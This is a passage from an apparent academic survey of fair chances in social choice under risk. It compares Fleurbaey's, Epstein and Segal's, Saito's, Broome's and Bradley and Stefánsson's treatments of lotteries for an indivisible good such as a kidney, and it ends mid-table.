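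A milder aversion to inequality reduces the problem, but only a utilitarian formula removes it. With the square-root formula, each outcome of the toss has an equal equivalent of 0.25, so the hospital would overrule both patients whenever the drug is worth between 0.25 and 0.5.

Fleurbaey can answer that the patients agree only because neither knows who will lose. This explains why a planner might discount their agreement, but not why the planner may stop them from taking a risk they both understand. Fleurbaey acknowledges one remaining defence of Ex Ante Pareto, that people may have a right to take risks if they accept the consequences.

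The criterion also makes the value of one person's risk depend on how well off unaffected people are. In Fleurbaey's example, Bob has a utility of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0. Ann is indifferent between the two, but her gamble lowers the expected minimum from 2 to 1. If Bob's utility were above 4 or below 0, the gamble would not change the expected minimum. The dead are the clearest case of people who face no risk, so a planner judging a risk to people alive today might have to find out how well off past generations were. Leaving out the dead would make the verdict depend on when the evaluation is made.

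Fleurbaey considers a modest rule that would prevent this. When some people share an equal risk and everyone else faces none, the rule requires the planner to follow the expected utilities of those at risk. Three options show that, when the coin is fair, this rule conflicts with any aversion to inequality.

| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles alone | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) |
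| Nobody gambles | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Both share a gamble | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

Ann's expected utility from gambling alone is 2.01, so by the rule her gamble is better than no gamble. The shared gamble gives each person only 1.99, so it is worse than no gamble and therefore worse than Ann's. But whichever way the coin lands, the shared gamble gives nearly the same total utility as Ann's and divides it equally. Someone averse to inequality would prefer it in both cases, and State Dominance would then make it at least as good overall, which contradicts the earlier ranking. If the aversion is very slight, differences smaller than 0.01 produce the same conflict. Fleurbaey proves that State Dominance and the rule together require a weighted sum of expected utilities. This strengthens Harsanyi's theorem, because it assumes much less than full Ex Ante Pareto.

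Another objection is that many people want to avoid disasters, and would accept one certain death rather than a 50% chance of two, a preference that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney studied. If the two patients will die without treatment, this preference favours giving the kidney to A over option S, which saves both or neither, whereas the expected minimum favours S. Fleurbaey suspects that the preference rests on an illusion. It seems fairer for ten people to share a one-in-ten chance that all ten gain $10 than for one of them to gain $10 for certain, and he sees no reason to reverse this for losses. He makes an exception for deaths that would also prevent future people from existing, as when a disaster could wipe out a population.

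### Fair chances and the curve over expected utilities

Epstein and Segal replace independence for the social ranking with two conditions on lotteries that are equally good overall. Mixture symmetry requires that swapping the chances in a mixture of two such lotteries leaves it equally good. For example, a mixture with a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second must be as good as one with a two-thirds chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second. Otherwise, they argue, the ranking would favour one side after judging that the two sides' claims balance. Randomisation preference requires that if some people prefer one lottery and others prefer the other, an even mixture of the two is better than either.

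Given continuity, these conditions hold if and only if the social ranking follows a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each person's utility and favours averages over extremes. For two patients treated symmetrically, one example is

W = λ(U_A² + U_B²) + 2U_A U_B,

where U_A and U_B are their expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. As λ approaches 1, W approaches the square of the sum, and the ranking becomes utilitarian. At λ = 0, W is twice the product and ranks options as Nash welfare does. Epstein and Segal show that it can also be written in terms of the square of the average utility minus a multiple of the variance, so inequality in expected utilities counts against an option.

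With λ = 0.5, giving the kidney to A scores 0.5 and tossing a coin scores 0.75. If the kidney is worth 1.01 to A and 1 to B, the toss still scores higher than giving it to A, although an expected utility maximiser would have to give it to A. The best lottery then gives A a chance of about 50.5%. That chance rises to about 73% if the kidney is worth 1.5 to A, and to 100% if it is worth 2. The formula therefore balances B's claim to a chance against A's larger benefit, and the weight on each depends on λ.

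The case for mixture symmetry is somewhat delicate because it depends on rejecting a seemingly natural extension to three equally good lotteries, in which the probabilities of any two can be swapped while the third keeps its own. If the third lottery is the same as the second, this extension makes every mixture of the two equally good, so a coin toss has no value. Epstein and Segal reject the extension because the third lottery breaks the symmetry between the other two. It is reasonable to distinguish the two-lottery and three-lottery cases this way, but someone who did not already value the toss might not do so.

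Grant and colleagues reach fair chances through Harsanyi's impartial observer. When independence applies separately to the observer's imaginary lottery and each individual's real one, the observer ranks options by

V = Σ zᵢ φᵢ(Uᵢ),

where zᵢ is the observer's probability of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function. They call this generalised utilitarianism. If every φᵢ is a straight line, it is Harsanyi's theory. As long as no option is worse for everyone than another, every φᵢ is concave, which means it never curves upwards, exactly when the observer weakly prefers real chances to accidents of birth. With equal probabilities and the square root for both patients, giving the kidney to A scores 0.5 and tossing the coin scores about 0.71.

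Since V adds up one term per person, a change in Ann's prospect has the same value however well off Bob is. Fleurbaey's criterion lacks this advantage. The functions in V can also differ between people to allow for their own attitudes to risk. But V does not guarantee a preference for fair chances. Grant and colleagues describe an observer who is nearly indifferent to risk in a society where everyone else finds it very unpleasant. This observer might prefer people's fates to be settled by the time they are born, to spare them the discomfort of uncertainty.

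### The cost of ignoring how fates are connected

Fleurbaey gives an example of the conflict with State Dominance that is more troubling than the coin toss. Suppose the far north and the tropics each have a utility of 5. Climate change will leave one of them with 10 and the other with 1, and each is equally likely to gain. Each region's expected utility rises to 5.5, so the change is an improvement by Ex Ante Pareto. But the minimum, the quadratic formula with λ = 0.5 and the square-root version of generalised utilitarianism would all rank the change below the status quo if the planner knew which region would gain.

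Supporters of fair chances will find this verdict harder to defend than the coin toss. The kidney is indivisible, so one patient must go without it, and the most the hospital can offer both is a fair chance. In the climate example, each region could have kept 5. Under the ex ante measure, an expected gain of 0.5 each justifies a severe inequality that is certain to occur.

The ex ante measure also ranks the coin toss and option S equally for every choice of W, because the patients' expected utilities do not depend on whether they win together or one wins at the other's expense.

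The two measures sometimes favor the same option when the expected sum is equal for both. Fleurbaey discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people will pay more to rescue identified victims than to prevent future deaths, even when prevention saves more lives. Suppose one trapped miner will certainly die without help, and 100 other people each face a 1% risk of death. A budget could reduce either the miner's risk to 10% or each other person's risk to 0.1%. Each choice prevents 0.9 deaths on average. Prevention leaves both the lowest chance of survival and the probability that everyone survives at 0, while rescue raises the first to 90% and, if the risks are independent, the second to about 33%.

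### Six properties that cannot all hold

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that better formulas cannot remove these conflicts. They consider a chooser who ranks payoffs to himself and to someone else, where the payoffs may depend on a fair coin. They define six properties weak enough that most people who care about fairness would accept some of them.

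1. Independence: the usual axiom, but only for mixtures made with a fair coin.
2. Ex ante fairness for you: there is some sacrifice for the other person that the chooser would not need to make under certainty, but would strictly prefer to make when the other side of the coin is much worse for that person.
3. Ex ante fairness for me: the chooser would pass up some gain at the other person's expense under certainty, but would take it when the other side of the coin is much worse for the chooser.
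4. Ex post fairness: for at least some payoffs, the chooser prefers that both people do well or badly together rather than one doing well when the other does badly.
5. Correlation invariance: the chooser's ranking of lotteries over his own payoffs stays the same if the other person's payoffs on heads and tails are swapped.
6. State independence: swapping heads and tails for both people makes no difference.

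Their example of the second property compares 8 for the chooser and 5 for the other person with 7 for each. Suppose the chooser likes (8, 5) at least as much as (7, 7), and is then offered two coin flips. Both give (1000, 0) on heads, but on tails one gives (8, 5) and the other gives (7, 7). Heads is so unfair to the other person that the chooser may strictly prefer the flip with (7, 7) on tails. Independence rules out this preference because the two flips have the same heads result, so independence is incompatible with the second property. The third property conflicts with independence for the same reason.

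Correlation invariance causes the other conflict. Suppose one coin pays both people 1 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays the chooser 1 on heads and the other person 1 on tails, and the chooser prefers the first coin. The other person wins on tails either way, so the chooser prefers to win on tails too. If the other person wins on heads instead, correlation invariance requires the chooser still to prefer tails, and so to prefer opposite outcomes to a shared one. But state independence makes these the same two lotteries with the sides of the coin relabelled, so this contradicts his first preference. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that no transitive ranking can have properties 4, 5 and 6 together.

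A standard model of inequality aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt can illustrate these results. In the model, a person's score is their own payoff minus penalties for being behind or ahead of others. Suppose the penalty for being behind is larger.

| Property | Average the scores of the outcomes | Score the average payoffs | Mix the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Yes | No | No |
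| Ex ante fairness for you | No | Yes | Yes, with enough weight on average payoffs |
| Ex ante fairness for me | No | Yes | Yes, with enough weight on average payoffs |
| Ex post fairness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correlation invariance | No | Yes | No |
| State independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The formulas of Epstein and Segal and of Grant and colleagues treat correlation the same way as the middle column. Swapping the other person's payoffs between heads and tails leaves that person's expected utility unchanged, so these formulas cannot satisfy ex post fairness, whatever curve they use.

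### Mixing the two measures

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, begins with two brothers who find one ticket to the Super Bowl. A coin toss gives them equal chances, but the loser will envy the winner. Saito combines the two measures with a single parameter δ:

δ U(E[x]) + (1 − δ) E[U(x)],

where x is the list of payoffs and U is Fehr and Schmidt's function. Without risk, both terms equal U(x) and the formula reduces to their model. Saito reports that it fits experiments on probabilistic dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide the chances of winning a prize.

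With the minimum in place of U and equal weight on both terms, the three kidney options get different scores.

| Option | Minimum of the expected utilities | Expected minimum | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: give it to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| S: treat both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This is the intuitive order, which neither measure gives on its own. Fleurbaey objects that a mixture has the drawbacks of both of its parts, and the kidney case supports his objection. The coin toss scores 0.25 although both of its outcomes score 0, which violates State Dominance. A drug worth 0.4 to each patient scores 0.4, so it ranks above the toss even though both patients would prefer the toss. This violates Ex Ante Pareto.

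But these violations come from the intuition as much as from the formula. If the two patients count equally, preferring the toss to G violates State Dominance, and preferring S to the toss violates Ex Ante Pareto. Fleurbaey's objection is therefore a reason to doubt the intuitive ranking itself, unless the description of the outcomes leaves something out.

The mixture may also lead to odd choices. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) studies people who deliberately randomise according to Saito's model. It finds that a concern for fair chances can reverse their preferences, and that their choices can violate stochastic dominance, a basic requirement not to choose a lottery when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some.

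### Guarantees for chances and outcomes together

Researchers on fair division often set one standard for chances and another for outcomes, then look for a lottery that meets both, rather than ranking every option. An allocation is envy-free if nobody values another person's share more than their own. Aziz, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that a lottery that gives every good to one randomly chosen person is exactly envy-free in expected value, but its outcomes are as unequal as possible. With indivisible goods, no rule can always prevent envy once the lottery is drawn. A common weaker standard is envy-freeness up to one good, under which any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the other person's share.

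Aziz and colleagues prove that there is always a lottery that is envy-free ex ante, meaning no one prefers another person's chances to their own, and envy-free up to one good in every outcome, meaning any envy of another person would disappear if one good were removed from that person's share. The result holds when each person's value for a set of goods is the sum of their values for the individual goods.

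| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The algorithm treats the goods as cakes that both people eat at the same speed, each always eating their favourite remaining cake. They first eat half of good 1 each. Person 1 then eats good 2 while person 2 eats good 3, and they share good 4. The fraction of each good that a person eats becomes their probability of receiving it. Neither person envies the other's fractions, because each was always eating the cake they liked best among those left.

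The algorithm then divides each person's eating into periods long enough to eat one whole good. In the first period, person 1 ate half of good 1 and half of good 2, so person 1 has an equal chance of getting either one. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that a lottery over whole goods can match all the fractions at once while giving everyone one good per period. Here the lottery has two equally likely outcomes. Either person 1 gets goods 1 and 2 and person 2 gets goods 3 and 4, or person 1 gets goods 2 and 4 and person 2 gets goods 1 and 3.

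In the first outcome, person 2 values their own share at 7 and the other share at 93. Without good 1, the other share would be worth 3 to them. Each person values what they get in one period at least as much as anything another person gets in a later period, so only the other person's first good can cause envy, and removing that good always eliminates it. Before the draw, person 2 expects their own share to be worth 51 and the other share 49.

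When two patients need a single kidney, the outcome standard allows both giving it to patient A and tossing a coin, because the loser's envy would always disappear if the kidney were removed from the winner's allocation. The standard for chances requires equal probabilities, so it allows the coin toss but not giving the kidney directly to A.

Requiring efficiency as well can make the two standards incompatible. In another of Aziz and colleagues' examples, two goods are worth 1 and 2 to one person, and 1 and 3 to another. Envy-freeness up to one good requires each person to get one good. The strict form of efficiency they use also rules out any allocation if everyone could do better by dividing the goods into fractions. Only one allocation meets both requirements, and it gives the first person the less valuable good, so no lottery over the permitted allocations can give that person a fair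 chance.

### Where randomising helps and where it cannot

The choice of measure also affects how fair a rule can be when people may lie about their interests. In the facility problem of *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, each person wants the facility nearby and reports their location, and the rule must give nobody a reason to lie. The paper divides each rule's distance, under either measure, by the smallest possible maximum distance, so a ratio of 1 is perfect.

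On a line, tossing a coin to choose between the leftmost and rightmost reported locations achieves a ratio of 1 ex ante, because everyone's expected distance is half the distance between the two ends, which is also the furthest anyone would travel to the midpoint. But the person furthest from the chosen end must travel the whole length, and the best possible ratio ex post, for the expected maximum distance, is 1.5. In two dimensions, one randomised rule achieves 1.598 or better ex ante, while no rule can do better than about 1.605 ex post. The advantage disappears as the number of dimensions grows, because both ratios approach 2, which a rule can achieve without randomness by always building at the same person's reported location.

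Chen and Long (2026), in *Randomized Online Fair Division*, study goods that arrive one at a time, where a planner must give each one to someone immediately, without knowing what will arrive next. They prove that randomising cannot improve any guarantee that must hold in every possible outcome. Given a random rule with such a guarantee, the planner can replace it with a fixed rule that gives each good to the first person on a list who had any chance of receiving it under the random rule. The fixed rule always produces an outcome that the random rule could have produced, so it has the same guarantee.

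In this setting, no rule can give such a guarantee for even a fraction of several common standards. One is proportionality up to one good, which requires each of n people to have at least 1/n of what they think all the goods are worth, after adding at most one good from someone else's share. Chen and Long therefore also score each outcome by how much of the standard it meets, and average the scores over the random choices. A fixed rule can score arbitrarily close to 0 on the worst sequence of goods. Their randomised rule averages at least about 0.38 when there are many people, provided the sequence does not depend on the rule's random choices.

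This average is an ex post measure, since it scores outcomes before averaging. Randomising still improves it, because no single sequence of goods is bad for all of the rule's random choices. If the hospital knows everything about its two patients, a lottery's expected score cannot exceed the score of its best outcome. But a planner who must choose a rule before knowing which cases it will face can have a reason to randomise, even if they care only about fair outcomes.

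## Whether a fair chance can be counted as part of the outcome

If a hospital tosses a coin for its only kidney and patient B loses, B goes without treatment, just as if the hospital had given the kidney to A outright. Many people still think the toss was fairer to B. Defenders of expected utility can try to accommodate this judgement by describing outcomes more fully. If "A gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "A gets the kidney without a draw" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the toss can then have the higher expected utility without violating State Dominance. Whether this reply works depends partly on what a fair draw gives the loser.

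### Claims and partial fairness

John Broome set out his answer in his 1990 paper *Fairness*. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these duties claims. Students have a claim to proper teaching, for example, because their teachers owe it to them. Needing something does not always give a person a claim to it. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller imagines needing an onion for dinner. A neighbour he has helped might owe him one, but hardly anyone else does.

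Broome holds that fairness requires claims to "be satisfied in proportion to their strength". *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates this rule with a debtor, Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 is fair, since each gets half of what he is owed. Paying them 5 and 15, or nothing at all, is just as fair by this rule, because it only requires that both get the same fraction of what they are owed. Broome thinks Romeo should still pay out all 40, but he attributes this to a separate duty to satisfy claims rather than to fairness.

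When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither. That would waste a life-saving organ, so the hospital should accept some unfairness. If it simply gives the kidney to A, B has neither an equal chance nor an equal result. A coin toss gives them equal chances, but the result is still unequal. Broome describes the equal chance as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", and concludes that a lottery is less fair than giving the kidney to neither patient but fairer than giving it to one without a lottery.

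On this view, fairness is one consideration among several. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a family outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win a draw. He thinks their complaint about unfairness is valid, and the outing may not be valuable enough to outweigh it. Sometimes the benefits matter much more. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that when a rescuer can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but the rescuer should save the five without tossing it.

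Wintein and Heilmann deny that withholding a good can be perfectly fair. In their view, Romeo owes Abram 20 however he treats Benvolio, so paying Abram less is unfair to him. They also argue that people who create something together are jointly owed all of it. If the two patients are similarly owed the kidney jointly, wasting it would be unfair to them, and the toss could be the fairest option. Their view seems closer to what most people mean by fairness, but on both accounts the hospital has a reason to prefer the toss to giving the kidney to A.

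### Unequal claims and weighted lotteries

Broome says that weaker claims "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones". If one person's need is only very slightly greater than another's, it seems wrong to give the other person no chance. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) reads Broome as requiring a weighted lottery when people compete for a single indivisible good, with each person's chance proportional to the strength of their claim.

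The philosopher Brad Hooker finds it highly implausible that fairness requires a weighted lottery. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, and a life matters about a thousand times as much. A weighted lottery would give the second person roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker asks why anyone should take even that small a risk with the first person's life, and thinks it is completely fair to let the stronger claim win.

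Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require a lottery here, because a lottery can also be unfair. Giving the good to the person with the stronger claim denies the other person a chance, but a lottery might give the good to the person with the weaker claim. The first unfairness is worse when the claims are nearly equal. The second is worse when they are very unequal, because the lost chance is then tiny and a win for the person with the weaker claim would be seriously unfair. Piller points out that Broome recommends lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

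Whether a weighted lottery is fairer than giving the good to the stronger claimant depends on how much an unfair result counts relative to an unfair chance. Suppose two claims have 51% and 49% of the total strength. Giving the good to the stronger claimant denies the weaker one a 49% chance, which we can count as a loss of 0.49. In a weighted lottery, the weaker claimant has a 49% chance of winning, which would leave unmet a claim that is stronger by 0.02, so the expected loss is about 0.01. If the claims are 90% and 10%, the losses are 0.10 and 0.08. If an unfair result counts twice as much as an unfair chance, the lottery is fairer in the first case but not in the second. If they count equally, the lottery is always fairer, even when one person could lose their life and the other only a finger.

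Piller acknowledges that this weighting must come from outside Broome's theory. That protects the theory from Hooker's example, but leaves it without a general answer about when to hold a weighted lottery. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also object that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate. Piller replies that calculating them is sometimes easy, as when one person has worked nine hours on a shared task and another has worked one. When people can make only a rough comparison, such as between an arm and a finger, he suggests they could pick the weights at random from a reasonable range.

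### Whether a lost chance is worth anything

Broome's phrase "surrogate satisfaction" suggests that the loser of a lottery gets a substitute for the good. Henning argues in *From Choice to Chance?* that a chance is not a substitute. He imagines several hungry people and one can of food. The organisers could give everyone a can opener and then decide who gets the can, or hand one person the can and an opener together. Under the first procedure, everyone should want an opener, but that is no reason to prefer that procedure. It would be a mean joke to tell the people who stay hungry that at least they got an opener.

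Henning applies the same reasoning to chances. Suppose a rescuer can save only A or B, and will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. B thinks the name is equally likely to be A's or B's, so B expects a 50% chance of survival either way and seems to have no reason to pay for the coin toss. If a fair chance were an extra benefit, B should be willing to pay for it, or even to accept slightly worse odds of survival to get it. Henning argues that treating it as an extra benefit is double counting, because B's chance would count once as the probability of rescue and again as a good in itself.

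After the toss, the chance seems to be worth even less. Henning quotes Caspar Hare's remark that people who die are not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living. He adds that if B lost the toss, B would gladly accept an offer from the authorities to annul it and hold another with much worse odds. But an annulled toss would never have given B a real 50% chance, because its result would not have been binding.

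These are strong arguments against treating a lost chance as a consolation prize. Piller thinks they miss Broome's point, which is that the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, not that it partly satisfies B's claim to a kidney. A candidate who loses an honest election has no more power than one who loses a rigged election, but only the second has been cheated. Similarly, B may be no better off after losing a fair toss than after getting no chance at all, but still have less to complain about. Broome's wording is less clear, since he writes in one passage that the argument works only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of the person's claim. But the argument is better on Piller's reading.

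Henning also doubts that fair treatment requires equal chances. If a lottery is meant to keep prejudice out of the decision, other methods would work as well. The rescuer could pick a day of the year at random and save whoever has the next birthday. If A's birthday is a week before B's, A's chances are far better, but no prejudice affects the choice. Henning thinks even picking someone on a whim can be enough. Someone who believes that B still has a complaint in the birthday case must value equal chances for their own sake. Whether fairness requires equal chances or only the absence of prejudice affects how to describe the outcomes, because A can be chosen without prejudice even when the chances were unequal.

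### A bonus for a fair draw

A fair draw can affect how good an outcome is even if it doesn't benefit the loser. In *Weighing goods* (1991), Broome defends expected utility by including fairness in the description of outcomes. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, argues that the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened. For example, when A wins a coin toss for a kidney, it is still true that B would have got it if the coin had landed the other way.

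In an example from an online discussion of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a parent has one car to give to a son or a daughter and would rather toss a coin than choose arbitrarily. The parent assigns a utility of 10.1 to either child getting the car after a coin toss, and 10 to either child getting it by arbitrary decision. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10.1 + 0.5 × 10.1 = 10.1, so it is better than arbitrarily giving the car to either child.

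With the bonus of 0.1, a small difference in benefit also no longer decides who gets the car. If the car is worth 10.05 to the son and 10 to the daughter, the toss has an expected utility of 10.125, compared with 10.05 for giving it to the son. The son gets the car outright only if it is worth at least 0.2 more to him than to his sister.

The difficulty comes from the phrase "after a coin toss". Suppose the bonus applies whenever the parent holds a draw. A draw that gives the son a 99% chance and the daughter 1% then gets the same bonus as a fair one. If the car is worth slightly more to the son, the unfair draw is worth more than the fair one, about 10.15 against 10.125. There is no best draw, because the value keeps rising as the son's chance approaches 100%, then drops to 10.05 when he is certain to win.

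Giving the bonus only to exactly even draws would avoid this, but a draw at 51 to 49 would then be no better than an arbitrary decision. The natural solution is to shrink the bonus gradually as the draw becomes less equal. If p is the son's chance, one suitable bonus is 0.4p(1 − p), which is 0.1 for an even draw and 0 when either child is certain to win.

| Son's chance | Value with a flat bonus | Value with a bonus of 0.4p(1 − p) |
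|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 75% | 10.1 | 10.075 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 10.004 |
| 100%, no draw | 10 | 10 |

The last column gives sensible results, but the value is no longer a straight-line function of the chances. It follows the same kind of curve as Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula. When two patients have chances p and 1 − p of a kidney worth 1 to either, their example formula reduces to λ + 2(1 − λ)p(1 − p), which is also a constant plus a multiple of p(1 − p). Epstein and Segal obtained this curve by giving up independence for the social ranking. Redescribing the outcomes gives the same ranking of draws and differs only in putting the curve inside the utilities.

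### Whether redescription makes the axioms empty

If outcomes can include any fact about the lottery that produced them, any ranking of lotteries by a score can be written as a ranking by expected utility. Let V(L) be any score for a lottery L. If we describe each outcome of L as "this happened, and L produced it" and give it the utility V(L), then the expected utility of L is V(L). For example, an official who thinks the best lottery gives A exactly a 37% chance would satisfy the axioms.

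Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. If A gets the kidney by a coin toss, the colour of the coin doesn't justify a preference, so it doesn't belong in the description of the outcome. If Broome's account of claims is right, the description should include whether B had a fair chance, because that does justify a preference. The rule also explains what was wrong with the flat bonus. A 99 to 1 draw between people with equal claims is nearly as unfair as no draw, so the mere fact that someone held a draw gives very little reason to prefer an outcome.

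The axioms therefore cannot settle Diamond's dispute with Harsanyi, because they constrain the ranking only after someone has decided whether fair treatment justifies a preference. Harsanyi could still argue that fair treatment does not justify one, but he could not establish this from independence alone. Diamond's supporters need an argument about fairness as well as an intuition about coin tosses.

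With this rule in place, Broome's theory can also explain the intuitive ranking of the three kidney options: treating both patients or neither (S) is better than the toss (C), which is better than giving the kidney to A (G). Broome regards unfairness as a harm to the person whose claim is neglected, so it can be part of that person's utility. For example, a patient might lose 0.1 in utility by going without while the other is treated, and another 0.1 by having had no chance.

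| Option | Expected utility for A | Expected utility for B | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: give it to A | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| C: toss a coin | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| S: treat both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

On these descriptions, the ranking satisfies both State Dominance and Ex Ante Pareto. The hospital would also choose the toss over a drug worth 0.4 to each patient, as both patients would want. The conflicts arose because the original utilities covered only treatment. But this solution works only if unfairness is bad for B even when B never notices it, and Hare's remark about lost chances should make us hesitate to accept that. Someone who thinks unfairness is bad without being bad for anyone can keep State Dominance, but has to give up the claim that C and S are equally good.

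### Outcomes that mention their own probability

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that nobody will ever face. Some of these lotteries are impossible if the outcomes include "A gets the kidney, having had a 50% chance of it". No lottery can produce that outcome with a probability of 90% or 100%, because A's chance of the kidney would then not have been 50%. The independence and continuity axioms both rely on mixing outcomes in any proportion, which is impossible when an outcome's description includes its own probability.

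The parent can still decide using the numbers 10.1 and 10, but the theorem no longer supplies or justifies them. In the usual theory, a utility of 10.1 would reflect which gambles the parent would accept. Some of those gambles are now contradictory, so the number is partly just a restatement of how much the parent cares about fairness.

Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory avoids this problem. It ranks propositions instead of all possible lotteries, and the value of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true. "The hospital tosses a fair coin" can be true with A winning or with B winning, and its value is the average of the two, so nobody has to imagine a fair toss that A is certain to win. The drawback is that a person's preferences no longer fully determine their probabilities, and they determine utilities less precisely. This seems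 acceptable, especially as Broome has proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem in this framework. However, the values being averaged can still depend on the chances, so the theory does not restore a straight-line value for the lottery.

### Aversion to inequality and aversion to risk

Without assuming State Dominance, Bradley and Stefánsson show what must be true for a lottery to be better than giving a good to one person. They suppose that $100 can go to Ann or Bob outright, or that each can have a 50% chance of it. Which option is better depends on two amounts. The certainty equivalent, c, is the amount that, if received for certain, would be as good for a person as their chance in the lottery. The other, e, is the equal equivalent, in dollars, of giving the $100 to one of them.

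If Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk, the lottery is as good for each of them as having c for certain. By Ex Ante Pareto, it is as good overall as giving c to both. Giving the $100 outright to one of them is, by definition, as good overall as giving e to both. So the lottery is better than giving the money outright exactly when c is greater than e, that is, when the social ranking is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk.

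For example, if Ann and Bob are neutral about risk, c is $50. A planner who dislikes inequality might set e at $40 and would then prefer the lottery. If Ann and Bob instead dislike risk enough to make c $40, and the planner is neutral about inequality, then e is $50 and giving the money to one of them is better. When c and e are equal, the two options are equally good, as State Dominance requires. This fits the earlier finding that Harsanyi's premises make society exactly as averse to inequality as individuals are to risk.

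The result turns the disagreement about coin tosses into the question of whether society should be more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk. One reason it should be is that a person who takes a risk accepts a possible loss for the sake of their own possible gain, whereas Ann's gain does nothing for Bob when she gets the money outright. This reason is not decisive. If Ann and Bob have different attitudes to risk, the lottery is still better when e is below both of their certainty equivalents and worse when e is above both. When e is between them, the answer depends on how the planner combines their interests.

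Some theories of individual risk make the lottery harder to justify. In rank-dependent utility theory, which Lara Buchak defends, a person can give an improvement less weight than its probability. Bradley and Stefánsson consider two patients who square the probability, so that each values a 50% chance of a kidney at a quarter of a kidney. The toss then has a total value of 0.5, while giving the kidney to one patient has a value of 1. Other versions of the theory give extra weight to small probabilities. Under these, a planner who added up people's prospects might hold a lottery among three patients but give something up to avoid a lottery between two. That difference looks more like a by-product of the formula than a view about fairness.

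### Chances as goods in their own right

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory they call chance-sensitive utility, in which people can value a chance of a good as well as the good itself. They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so going from no chance to 50% is worth more than going from 50% to certainty. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth 0.55 to each of two patients, tossing a coin for it has a total value of 1.1, compared with 1 for giving it to A. Even a planner who only adds up the value of people's prospects would then toss the coin.

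In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson take a separate reason for assuming that chances have diminishing marginal value from a puzzle described by Daniel Ellsberg. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person wins a prize by guessing the colour of the next ball drawn. Many people would rather let a fair coin choose the colour than pick one themselves. Whatever the urn contains, the coin guarantees a 50% chance of winning, while a bet on red could have any chance from 0 to 100%. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the same attitude explains this preference and the preference for giving two people equal chances. If chances have diminishing marginal value, it is better to even them out, whether between two people or between the possible contents of an urn.

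This gives Bradley and Stefánsson an answer to Henning, who says that anyone willing to pay for a coin toss instead of the written name probably just dislikes unknown odds. On their view, disliking unknown odds is one way of valuing chances. But even if one hypothesis could explain both preferences, chances may not be good for people. People might avoid the urn because they suspect a trick, and favour the coin toss for patients because they think it is fair. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that a chance is good for a person whether or not the person wants it, which the can opener example calls into question.

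The theory also makes fairness depend on temperament. If chances are worth more to an adventurous patient than to an anxious one, an uneven draw may have the highest total value even though both would benefit equally from the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this, but note that planners rarely know patients' temperaments, and that favouring people who like risk would encourage recklessness. A planner who also cares about equality might still choose an even draw.

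They leave open whether to give up State Dominance or to keep it by including chances in the outcomes. For two patients and one kidney, the choice makes no practical difference, because the value of a draw is nonlinear in the chances either way. Like any ex ante measure, their theory ranks the toss and option S equally when it counts only people's prospects. To prefer S, the planner must also care how the results are distributed.

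### Fair chances within an ex post measure

In *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) score each final distribution and average the scores, as an ex post measure does, but let each score depend on how much everyone could have expected beforehand. The work is still in progress, and they present two families of formulas as examples.

The first family starts with the equal equivalent of the final distribution and multiplies it by

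ψ⁻¹( average of ψ(1 + Eᵢ) ) / ( 1 + average of Eᵢ ),

where Eᵢ is the amount person i could expect and ψ is an increasing function that flattens out, such as the square root. The fraction is 1 when everyone had the same expectation and less than 1 when some had better prospects than others. The second family instead gives more weight, within each final distribution, to people whose prospects were worse.

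The table applies both families to the kidney options, using square roots for the equal equivalent and for ψ in the first. In the second, each person's weight is proportional to 2 − Eᵢ.

| Option | No adjustment for prospects | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: give it to A | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.111 |
| C: toss a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
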